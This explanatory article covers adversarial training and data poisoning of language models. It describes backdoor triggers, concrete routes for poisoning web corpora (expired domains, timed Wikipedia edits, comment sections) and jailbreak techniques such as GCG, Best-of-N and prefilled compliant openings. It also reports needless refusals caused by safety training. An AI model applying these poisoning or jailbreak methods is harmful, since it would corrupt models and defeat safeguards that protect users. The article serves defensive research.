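# Adversarial training and deliberate data poisoning in the development of AI models

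## The stages of training and the attacks each one faces

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a machine-learning model, adds the attacks to its training data, and trains it to respond properly to them, so that the model becomes more resistant to attack. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes or adds training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Developers also poison data on purpose, in a copy of a training run whose model no customer will use, to test whether their checks would detect it. Both ideas developed mainly through work on image classifiers in the 2010s. Researchers and companies now apply them to large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

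A language model goes through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference or reinforcement learning, and updates after release. Each stage uses different data from different people, and a fault introduced early usually takes the most work to undo.

### What enters at each stage

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, most of it from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus. Anyone who can put text on a public page can therefore try to get it into the training data. The developer's main means of control at this stage is curation. Programs extract the text of each page, guess its language, discard pages that break rules of thumb about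 length or punctuation, and delete near-duplicates. People read only a tiny fraction of the result. If poison is discovered after pretraining, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

Supervised fine-tuning then shows the model sample prompts and the answers the developer wants. The datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining, and their examples come from contractors, users, other models and public collections. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count more than 100,000 public datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face alone. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies outside contributors as a source of attacks, since anyone allowed to submit examples could submit bad ones for a task of their choosing. The developer has more options for defense here than in pretraining,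 because people can read a fair share of the data, and if some of it proves tainted, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat the stage.

In preference learning, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, often using a second model that has learned to score answers as the raters would. In reinforcement learning on programming or mathematics, a program that checks the result may supply the score instead. A dishonest rater or anyone with access to the scoring program can corrupt this stage. One published attack hides a cue in preference data so that an otherwise well-behaved model stops refusing requests whenever the cue appears. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this attack through public data filters in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. A developer can check raters against one another, rebuild the scoring model, or discard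 the run and restart from the fine-tuned version.

After a model's release, developers train it further on conversations and user ratings, and customers fine-tune their own copies. In a well-known early case, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours online because exchanges with troll users had led it to post offensive tweets, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). A developer who hosts the model can roll back to an earlier version, add filters, or fine-tune it against a newly reported attack, but one who has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) cannot recall the copies.

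### Attacks on a finished model and attacks on training

Some attacks change a model's input rather than its weights. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model fail, classically a photograph with changes too faint for a person to see. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, hoping to override the user's request. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a trade article, mentions an experiment in which a prompt injection made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account.

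*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that adversarial examples have a natural limit that jailbreaks lack. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog does not count as fooling a classifier, so researchers settled on small changes, for instance at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, and compared defences under that rule. Any text may be a jailbreak, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it, and defenders have no comparable rule for deciding when the search for attacks is complete.

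Poisoning happens earlier and changes the model's weights. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular word, sentence or style of writing. Other poisoning needs no trigger. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that praised one carmaker over a rival, and the models came to favour that carmaker in ordinary comparisons of the two. Fendley and colleagues distinguish these attacks from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

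An attacker can use the same web page for prompt injection or data poisoning. If a chatbot fetches the page while answering a question, hidden instructions on it may affect the chatbot immediately, but only for that conversation. If the page is included in a later pretraining corpus, its content may have a lasting effect on every copy of the model trained on it.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker can reach, what the attacker knows, and what resources the attacker has. Claims about attacks and defences hold only under the threat model they assume. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, assumed a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary" who can alter what a few web addresses return. This attacker knows which addresses a dataset lists, because the list is public, but cannot change the captions stored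 beside them. Graf and colleagues assumed even less access. Their attacker posts comments like any other visitor and does not know which pages a crawler will take, but can first test the text on publicly released filters. A person who downloads a model and fine-tunes it is far more powerful. Older work on adversarial examples excluded such attackers, but Rando and colleagues observe that work on language models now often includes them.

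An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it, so a defence that stops every published attack may still fail against an adaptive one.

In poisoning, the attacker's budget is usually a poison count (the number of poisoned examples) or a poisoning rate (their share of the training data). For a fixed count, the rate falls as the dataset grows. A count of 250 documents is 0.025% of a million documents and 0.000025% of a billion, so a defender who considers only percentages may rule out an attack that takes little effort.

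### Why a backdoored model passes its exams

Three measures recur throughout the research. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. For a backdoor, each attempt is a prompt that contains the trigger. Clean accuracy, or accuracy without the trigger, is the share of ordinary prompts that the model handles correctly. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts containing something close to the trigger that the model handles correctly.

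The figures in this table are invented.

| Test prompts | Number | Correct answers, unpoisoned model | Correct answers, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 1,000 | 912 | 910 |
| Questions with a near-miss trigger | 200 | 183 | 182 |
| Questions with the exact trigger | 200 | 182 | 6 |

An ordinary evaluation covers only the top row. The models differ there by two questions, which is within the sampling error of about nine, so a developer would have no reason to prefer either. On the exact trigger, the backdoored model gave the attacker's answer 194 times out of 200, an attack success rate of 97%. Testers will rarely expose the backdoor by chance. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 questions has roughly a 0.1% chance of including it. Guessing almost the right phrase does not help much either, because it produces the results in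 the middle row.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on partly poisoned data. The backdoor worked, while accuracy stayed high on inputs without the trigger and on inputs with a near-match to it.

Attack success is harder to score for jailbreaks, because someone must decide whether an answer is really harmful. Researchers commonly use another language model to decide. Rando and colleagues warn that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless, and that an attack may fool the judge as well as the target model.

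### Getting poison into public data

Most early literature assumed the attacker could already write to the training set. Carlini and colleagues found two ways an attacker could get that access.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can choose which images later users download from it. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, for $60. Researchers bought a few domains for each dataset they studied, served nothing from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases.

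The other route was to edit Wikipedia. Its editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but training sets draw on periodic snapshots, and the snapshot program visited articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before the program reached an article would stay in that snapshot even if editors later reverted it. From past edit logs, the team conservatively estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, assuming no rate limits or bans. Wikipedias in 22 of 35 other languages were easier to poison than the English one.

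Six of the image datasets have since added checksums, which let a downloader reject any picture that has changed. Checksums also exclude usable pictures, because even harmless resizing changes them. Of 2.9 million pictures from one 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their originals. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to attack two of the datasets and found none.

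Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues turned to the rest of the web and to its comment sections. They estimated the chance that a comment attempted on a randomly chosen crawled page ends up in training data by multiplying the chances of three steps:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

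At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, must try about 190,000 pages. That may overstate the work, because an attacker can see which pages have comment sections and skip the rest. This removes the first factor and raises the odds to about 4% per page, or some 6,300 pages. But the estimate also ignores spam defences that do not show in a page's code, which would increase the work. It also rests on a single filtering pipeline. The team simulated the comments and posted none on live sites. They also tried advertisements, which failed because the text of an advertisement does not appear in the page that Common Crawl stores.

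### Deliberate attempts

By 2026 some people were openly poisoning the web. Poison Fountain, a service that appeared in December 2025, generates text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. The security news site Red Hot Cyber reports that the service's supporters distrust regulation and see sabotage as the only way to halt AI development. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 68% of them. The public filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from the code-hosting site GitHub.

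Very little of the material seems to have spread widely. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that run such tools, and only 14 of them came from Poison Fountain. Most came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset, and found one Nepenthes page. They did not train a model on the output, so they have no evidence of an effect. The figure of 250 documents does not apply to Poison Fountain, because it refers to documents that all teach the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain scatters unrelated mistakes. Operators of commercial crawlers do not publish what they collect, so it is unknown what those crawlers have picked up.

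Artists have taken up poisoning in larger numbers. Nightshade, a tool that alters images so that they mislead image generators, was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days in 2024. In its developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could spoil the generator Stable Diffusion XL's response to a chosen prompt. Later work cited by Zhang and colleagues found that such alterations become less effective once the people training the model adapt.

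The campaign with the most visible results is a political one by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov describes the network's effort to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and reports that the Atlantic Council's researchers found popular chatbots citing its domains. The campaign has therefore affected deployed products, but not necessarily through poisoning, because a chatbot with web search can cite a page it has just fetched without any change to its weights.

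No protest campaign is known to have had a comparable effect on a commercial model's training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* attributes the difficulty of poisoning commercial models to AI companies' filtering and review, and describes the narrower systems of hospitals and banks as more exposed. The filtering argument deserves some caution because bad code easily passed the public filters. The companies' own filters may be better, but outsiders have not tested them.

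### Two uses of attacks by developers

A developer can make use of both kinds of attack. Adversarial training deals with attacks on the finished model. The developer searches for inputs that defeat the current version, trains the model on them, and searches again. How much protection this provides depends on how well the search covers what a real attacker would try.

A planted-poison test checks defences against attacks on training. The developer chooses a trigger, poisons a copy of the training run, and sees whether filters remove the poison, whether auditors who don't know the trigger can find it, and whether later training removes the poison's effect. Because the developer knows the trigger, they can also measure how the model behaves when that exact trigger appears, which an ordinary evaluation misses.

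## How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a network's weights so that its average loss is small, the loss being a number that measures how bad the network's output is on one example. Adversarial training adds a step. For each example, the developer looks for the allowed change to the input that makes the loss largest, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of those worst-case losses:

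min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for the correct output and L for the loss. E is the average over the training distribution, δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. Researchers call this a min-max problem. The maximisation is the inner attack, and the developer has to repeat it throughout training because every update to the weights changes which inputs make the network fail.

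A classifier with two weights can show the effect. Suppose it multiplies the two coordinates of its input by the weights (2, -1), adds the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The input (1, 0.5), for which "yes" is correct, scores 2 × 1 - 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. An attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.6. The best attack lowers the first coordinate, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The result is (0.4, 1.1), which scores -0.3. The attacker has lowered the score by 0.6 × (2 + 1) = 1.8 and flipped the answer. With weights of (2, 0), the original score is 2 and the attacker can lower it by only 1.2, to 0.8, so the answer stays "yes".

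Training on the attacked input moves the weights in that direction. This example uses the logistic loss, a common choice for yes-or-no classifiers, and a step size of 1. One update on the original input changes the weights from (2, -1) to about (2.18, -0.91), and the attacker can still push the score down to -0.13. One update on the attacked input instead changes them to about (2.23, -0.37), and the worst-case score is then 0.49. The attacked input has a large second coordinate, so the update mainly shrinks the second weight, which the attacker was exploiting.

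That protection can reduce accuracy, because the second coordinate may carry useful information. If "yes" is also correct for the input (-0.2, -1), the weights (2, -1) give the right answer with a score of 0.6, while (2, 0) give the wrong answer with a score of -0.4. In language models, the main side effect is that they refuse harmless requests.

### Projected gradient descent

For the two-weight classifier, the signs of the weights reveal the worst change at once. Deep networks offer no such shortcut, so the developer must search. The method that became standard for images comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who used projected gradient descent (PGD) as the inner attack. It goes as follows:

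1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the allowed range around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
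5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the image that results.

On the two-coordinate example with steps of 0.25, the search goes from (1, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75), (0.5, 1) and then (0.25, 1.25). The last point lies outside the allowed range, so the projection moves it back to (0.4, 1.1), the worst case. The method has "descent" in its name although it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with ten steps, a weight update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

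Changing the weights also changes which input is worst, so updating them on the attacked input might not reduce the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues justified the update with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. For continuously differentiable functions, it lets one compute the gradient of the worst-case loss by finding the worst input and treating it as fixed. PGD may stop at an input that isn't the worst one, in which case the theorem does not strictly apply, but in their experiments the loss on the inputs PGD found still fell consistently during training. They also regarded PGD as a "universal" adversary, according to *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022), and argued that a network trained to withstand it would withstand a wide range of other attacks. That argument depends on real attackers staying inside the set Δ.

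### Why text is harder

A pixel can be made very slightly brighter, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. The developer can use a gradient to identify a replacement token that might raise the loss, but has to make the replacement and run the model again to check.

There is also no obvious Δ, because any text may be a jailbreak and two requests with no token in common can mean the same thing. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may refuse a request with a heavily optimised attack string, then comply when someone translates the plain request into a less common language or puts it in the past tense.

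Answers cause a further problem because they unfold token by token. A classifier gives one label, whereas each token a language model writes depends on the tokens before it. A model that has learned to open with a refusal may still continue helpfully if its answer somehow opens with "Sure". Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, state the objective in terms of whole answers:

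min over θ of E [ max over x̃ in A(x) of E [ h(x, y) ] ]

In this version x is a harmful request, A(x) is the set of prompts an attacker could build from it, and y is an answer the model generates to the attacked prompt x̃. The value of h is 1 if the answer helps with the original request and 0 if it doesn't. No one can compute the maximum or the minimum exactly, so developers approximate the maximum by running an attack algorithm and usually approximate the minimum by training the model to give a prewritten refusal to each attacked prompt.

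### What the inner attack searches

The most literal approach is to search over tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and alters it until the model is likely to begin a compliant answer. With s for the added string and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the desired answer, the algorithm minimises

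-Σ log p(yₜ | x, s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In each round, GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for every position in s. It then tries a random sample of single replacements on the model and keeps the best one for the next round. An attack can take hundreds of rounds, each with many runs of the model, so starting afresh for every training example would be very slow. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), the adversarial training method in the HarmBench benchmark (Mazeika et al., 2024), reduces the computation by keeping a pool of attack strings. The developer improves some of them with a few GCG rounds, updates the model's weights, and then continues from the same strings. Token search still took so much computation that most later methods moved the search inside the model.

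One place to search is the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. Embeddings are continuous, so the developer can shift them with gradients much as PGD shifts pixels. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), from Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), does this with a loss in two parts:

L = log p(harmful answer | x + δ) - log p(refusal | x + δ)

The inner attack chooses the shift δ to raise this loss, making the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and the weight update then lowers the loss. The shifted embeddings usually match no real token, so no user could type the attack, but training against it still helps the model resist attacks that users can type. Hu and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude more efficient than token search, and in their tests it cut GCG's success rate against Meta's Llama-3-8B from 39%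 to 4%.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) goes deeper and changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes in its middle layers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, write most versions of it in one form:

h′ = h + λ ε / ‖ε‖

The developer pushes the activation h in a direction ε with strength λ, and the model learns to refuse despite the push. Versions differ in how they choose the direction. In targeted LAT, the developer uses gradients to search for the ε that makes one prewritten harmful answer most likely. In refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the developer computes ε without a search, by subtracting the average activation for harmful prompts from the average for harmless ones. Adding this difference makes the later layers process a harmful request more like a harmless one. On the same hardware, Chen and colleagues measured 0.85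 seconds to construct one targeted attack and 0.24 seconds for one ReFAT attack.

A developer who searches a model's activations doesn't have to list every wording a user might try, and hopes that many wordings disturb the model in similar ways. But an artificial change to the activations may not resemble what any actual jailbreak does, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Training on attacks collected beforehand

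Some defences discussed alongside adversarial training have no inner attack. The developer assembles the training examples once and does not search for new ones as the weights change. This takes less computation and fits easily into ordinary fine-tuning, but the data never include the inputs that work best against the updated model. Researchers have since broken several such defences with attacks designed for them.

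Circuit breakers, from Zou and colleagues (2024), use a fixed collection of harmful requests and answers. During training, the developer penalises the model when its activations on this material resemble those of the original model, and when its activations on ordinary text differ from the original's. After training, a model that starts to write something harmful tends to produce nonsense instead, whatever the prompt. The method is appealing because the developer doesn't have to predict prompts. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GCG succeeded against a circuit-breaker model for only 3% of harmful requests, but Best-of-N, which tries many randomly garbled versions of a request, succeeded for 56%.

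StruQ, short for structured queries, addresses prompt injection. Its developers reserve separators to mark where the user's instruction ends and the outside material begins, and strip them from that material so that an attacker can't forge them. They then fine-tune the model on examples in which the material contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. Meta SecAlign, an openly released family of models, uses preference training for the same purpose. Each example has an injected instruction and two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the injected instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. In both cases the developers insert the injections using simple recipes, without optimising them against the model being trained.

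### Sampling new harmful requests

CAT and LAT search intensively around each training prompt, but the prompts come from a small fixed set. Hu and colleagues argue that this explains the failures on translations and past-tense rewordings. Training reduces the worst-case loss near a few hundred prompts, but the aim is to reduce it over everything people might write. Hu and colleagues therefore propose Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which also generates new prompts.

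An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can produce an answer to a prompt but has no direct way to produce a prompt for an answer. A diffusion language model starts from text with gaps and can fill them in anywhere. Hu and colleagues gave one such model, LLaDA-8B, the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request and had it fill in prompts that might have come before. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers for each behaviour. They then applied CAT to these 1,600 prompts. The full objective is

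min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(x + δ) ] + λ · KL

where the average runs over the generated prompts and L is the two-part loss above. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the trained model's predictions on ordinary conversations have moved from the original model's.

The paper bounds the difference between the worst-case loss on real prompts and the worst-case loss on generated ones. If the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most ε (in total variation distance, averaged over harmful answers), and the loss never exceeds M, the two losses differ by at most 2Mε. This supports the general idea more than any particular number, since nobody has the true distribution of harmful prompts needed to measure ε.

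Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The five attacks were GCG; Best-of-N; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request; direct sampling, which repeats the plain request in case one of the answers is harmful; and inpainting, which uses prompts from a diffusion model. On Llama, at least one attack succeeded for 36% of requests after DAT, compared with 77% for the best earlier method, MixAT, which mixes token and embedding attacks. On Qwen, the figures were 18% and 75%.

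Nearly all of that improvement comes from inpainting, whose success rate on Llama fell from 88% with CAT to 32% with DAT. One would expect DAT to do best against inpainting, because the attack makes its prompts in much the same way as the training method does, though for different requests. There is some reason to think inpainting prompts represent natural ones, since they transferred between models much more often than GCG strings did. GCG succeeded slightly more often against DAT (8%) than against CAT (4%). The perturbations were also necessary. When Hu and colleagues trained on the generated prompts without them, inpainting succeeded 23% of the time, but Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time.

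To measure needless refusals, they used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions that use the word "kill" innocently. Llama went from answering 66% of them to 46%, the same as with CAT. Qwen went from 75% to 46%, compared with 54% with CAT, so on Qwen the extra protection came with more needless refusals.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues later tested the released DAT models with their own implementation of the attacks and found the models less robust than first reported. At least one attack succeeded for 47% of requests on Llama and 44% on Qwen. Most results were close to the originals, but PAIR's success rate rose from 8% to 38% on Llama and from 0% to 35% on Qwen. Their version of PAIR also succeeded far more often against the undefended models, so the difference is probably due to how well each team's attacker rewrote the requests.

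### Simulating several kinds of failure at once

DAT uses more varied prompts, but its inner attack, like that of targeted LAT, still pushes the model towards a prewritten harmful answer. Chen and colleagues object that real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of harmful response, including role play, computer code and replies in other languages, and that a model trained only against direct compliance may not be ready for the rest. Their attack has no target answer. It looks for a set of pushes that each change the model's behaviour strongly and in a different way from the others.

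They add each of 64 directions in turn to the activations at layer 10 and record how the activations at layer 20 shift, averaged over a batch of eight harmful prompts. The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the inner attack maximises its nuclear norm:

max over v₁ … v₆₄ of ‖C‖*

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it grows when the columns are long and when they point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only about 1.41 if they are identical. A column is long only if the push moves different prompts in a similar way, because otherwise the shifts cancel in the average. The weight update then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all the pushes, while a KL term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

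Finding many directions together also takes less time per direction. Chen and colleagues report 0.012 seconds per attack, about a seventieth of the time targeted LAT takes, but the search uses roughly 64 times as much memory for activations.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and tried seven attacks, including GCG, attacks that search for jailbreak prompts automatically, one that gives the model examples to imitate, one that translates requests, and CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks. The results are average harmfulness scores from 0 to 100, so they aren't comparable with the success rates for DAT. The target-free method showed its clearest advantage against CodeChameleon, which scored 23.3 on the original Qwen model, between 18.9 and 20.2 on versions trained by four earlier methods, and 6.3 on the target-free version. The gains over earlier methods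 were smaller for the other attacks, and on Llama the attack with examples scored slightly higher against the target-free method than against targeted LAT, at 7.5 compared with 6.8.

An ablation on Qwen supports the explanation that the variety of directions matters. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 worked about as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with a single targeted direction. However, the method only adds linear perturbations to activations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real jailbreaks may disturb a model in more complicated ways.

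All three models refused harmless requests more often. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 12.5% for Qwen, from 10.0% to 19.5% for Llama, and from 1.2% to 4.2% for Mistral. These were the smallest increases of any method tested on Qwen and Llama, but DAT and two other methods led to fewer refusals on Mistral. The training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, so the increase may be larger on harmless prompts of a different kind.

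The refusal figures also call for caution because an earlier paper by several of the same researchers reports a much higher rate for targeted LAT. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method in which the model's weights stay fixed and a small separate network corrects its activations as it runs. It reports a 32.3% refusal rate for targeted LAT on OR-Bench with Mistral, while the later paper reports 4.7% for targeted LAT on the same benchmark and model family. Different training settings or ways of counting refusals may explain the gap, but it is larger than most of the differences between methods.

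### Training recovery after an unsafe start

DAT and the target-free method improve the inner attack, but both still teach the model a given refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues focus on the weight update. They distinguish the ability to start an answer safely from the ability to recover after an unsafe start. The second matters because some interfaces let users write the first words of the model's answer, and a model may occasionally produce a compliant opening by chance.

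Training a model on a fixed refusal gives little indication of whether it would recover from a compliant opening. The loss depends on the model's predictions at each point along that refusal, such as after "Sorry" and after "Sorry, I", but not on what it would predict after "Sure, here is". Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that, if a model's predictions at different points could vary independently, two models could have the same training loss even though one always recovered from a compliant opening and the other never did. Real networks share weights across these points, so training at one point affects the others, but the loss does not ensure that the effect is the desired one.

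In Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), the model instead trains on its own answers. Two copies start with the same weights. The student receives the attacked prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, receives the original harmful request, which it would normally refuse, and computes what it would write next at every point in the student's answer. If the student has begun to comply, the teacher's predictions often lead back towards a refusal. Training then moves the student's predictions p towards the teacher's predictions q by reducing

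KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

at each position, where the sum runs over possible next tokens v. Because the student's own probabilities weight the sum, the penalty falls mainly on tokens that the student favours and the teacher does not. If the student gave a 90% chance to continuing and 10% to refusing, and the teacher gave 5% and 95%, the divergence would be about 2.4. If the student gave 10% and 90%, it would be about 0.02. Only answers that an automatic judge marks as harmful count towards this part of the loss. A second part, which the paper calls the benign anchor, applies the same comparison to harmless prompts to keep the model's behaviour there from changing.

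A bound connects the loss to recovery. After any given opening, the student's and the teacher's chances of eventually refusing differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the total divergence over the rest of the answer. At K = 0.02, the chances differ by at most 10 percentage points, but at K = 2 the bound allows any difference. Copying the teacher closely helps only if the teacher itself would recover, so for Llama the researchers told the teacher in an extra instruction that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

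Qwen2.5-14B went through five rounds of training and Llama-3-8B went through seven. Before each round, a new set of attacks was built against the current model, which took about 228,000 attempts. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, inpainting and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts. The table gives each model's results on JailbreakBench and the share of XSTest prompts it answered. A JailbreakBench request counts as broken if any of DAT's five attacks succeeded.

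| Model | Training | Harmful requests broken | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | none added | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASD | 14% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT, then ASD | 1% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | none added | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | ASD | 8% | 44% |

On Llama, ASD did better than DAT in both columns. On Qwen, it gave more protection but also caused many more needless refusals. The Qwen model refused 68% of harmless prompts that contained a word with a second, dangerous meaning, up from 8% before training. It sometimes called a request to stop a Python program inappropriate and then explained how to do it. General knowledge suffered much less, and multiple-choice scores stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the original models'. A developer who looked only at those scores would miss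 most of the damage.

The attack figures probably make ASD look somewhat more effective than it is. Its training used the same kinds of attack as the test, although on different harmful requests. The researchers also chose Llama's seventh round because it had the best test result. The share of broken requests was 14% after two more rounds and 16% after three. Each model comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much of this variation is chance.

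The evidence that ASD teaches recovery is mixed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a compliant answer and let each model continue. On Qwen, the DAT model no longer refused explicitly once they supplied eight tokens, while the ASD model still refused in a substantial share of cases. On Llama, both models complied in 9% of cases after eight tokens, but the DAT model refused explicitly in 16% of cases and the ASD model in 6%. Most of the remaining DAT answers on both Qwen and Llama broke off or repeated the same token endlessly, which is harmless but suggests that DAT training did not control the model's behavior at those points in the answer. When the researchers sent plain harmful requests to the DAT version of Qwen 100,000 times, 99.7% of its answers were the same sentence.

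The benign anchor was essential. After one round of ASD, Llama answered 76% of the XSTest prompts when trained with the anchor and none when trained without it. Three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, with their own anchor, reduced the share of broken requests to 2%, but the resulting model answered fewer than 4% of the harmless prompts.

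## Where in development adversarial training is applied

The language-model methods described so far all start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Starting that late takes far less computation than starting in pretraining, but any training the developer does afterwards can weaken the protection.

### Pretraining

Microsoft researchers tried adversarial training from the beginning in 2020. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, worked with BERT, a model of about 110 million parameters (adjustable weights) that learns by filling in hidden words. Their method, ALUM, shifts the embeddings of a passage to change the model's predictions as much as possible, then trains the model to predict the same thing with and without the shift:

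min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + α · max over δ of L(f(x + δ), f(x)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's prediction and α, which was 10 in pretraining, is the weight of the second term. That term compares the model's predictions with each other rather than with the correct answer y, because several words may fit a gap equally well.

"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" reports training BERT on 13 gigabytes of Wikipedia for a million steps, using an adversarial training method called ALUM in the second half. Each attack was computed with a single gradient step, and the run took ten days on 16 graphics processors. An ordinary BERT, trained for 1.6 million steps to make the comparison fair, took about as long, so one adversarial step took roughly as long as 2.2 ordinary ones. On SQuAD, a reading test, the adversarial version scored 90.8, the longer-trained ordinary version 89.6 and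 the standard BERT 88.5. The robustness tests used fixed collections of deliberately difficult questions, which is a much weaker check than attacking the trained model.

Adversarial training that shifts embeddings may do more for accuracy than for security. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared methods and found that shifting embeddings significantly improved performance on new data, while altering the input text itself gave better robustness.

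Nobody appears to have published an adversarial pretraining run on a model anywhere near the size of current chatbots, and one likely reason is the computation required. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary weight update takes about as much as three forward passes. One gradient step on the embeddings adds about three more, which doubles the computation for the whole run, and a developer with that much computation could train a larger model instead. One round of token search using GCG with 128 candidate replacements takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes, so a single round on every training passage would multiply the computation for the run by about 45.

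It is also unclear what the developer would train against. Jailbreaks are meant to get around a model's refusals, but a pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has not learned to refuse anything.

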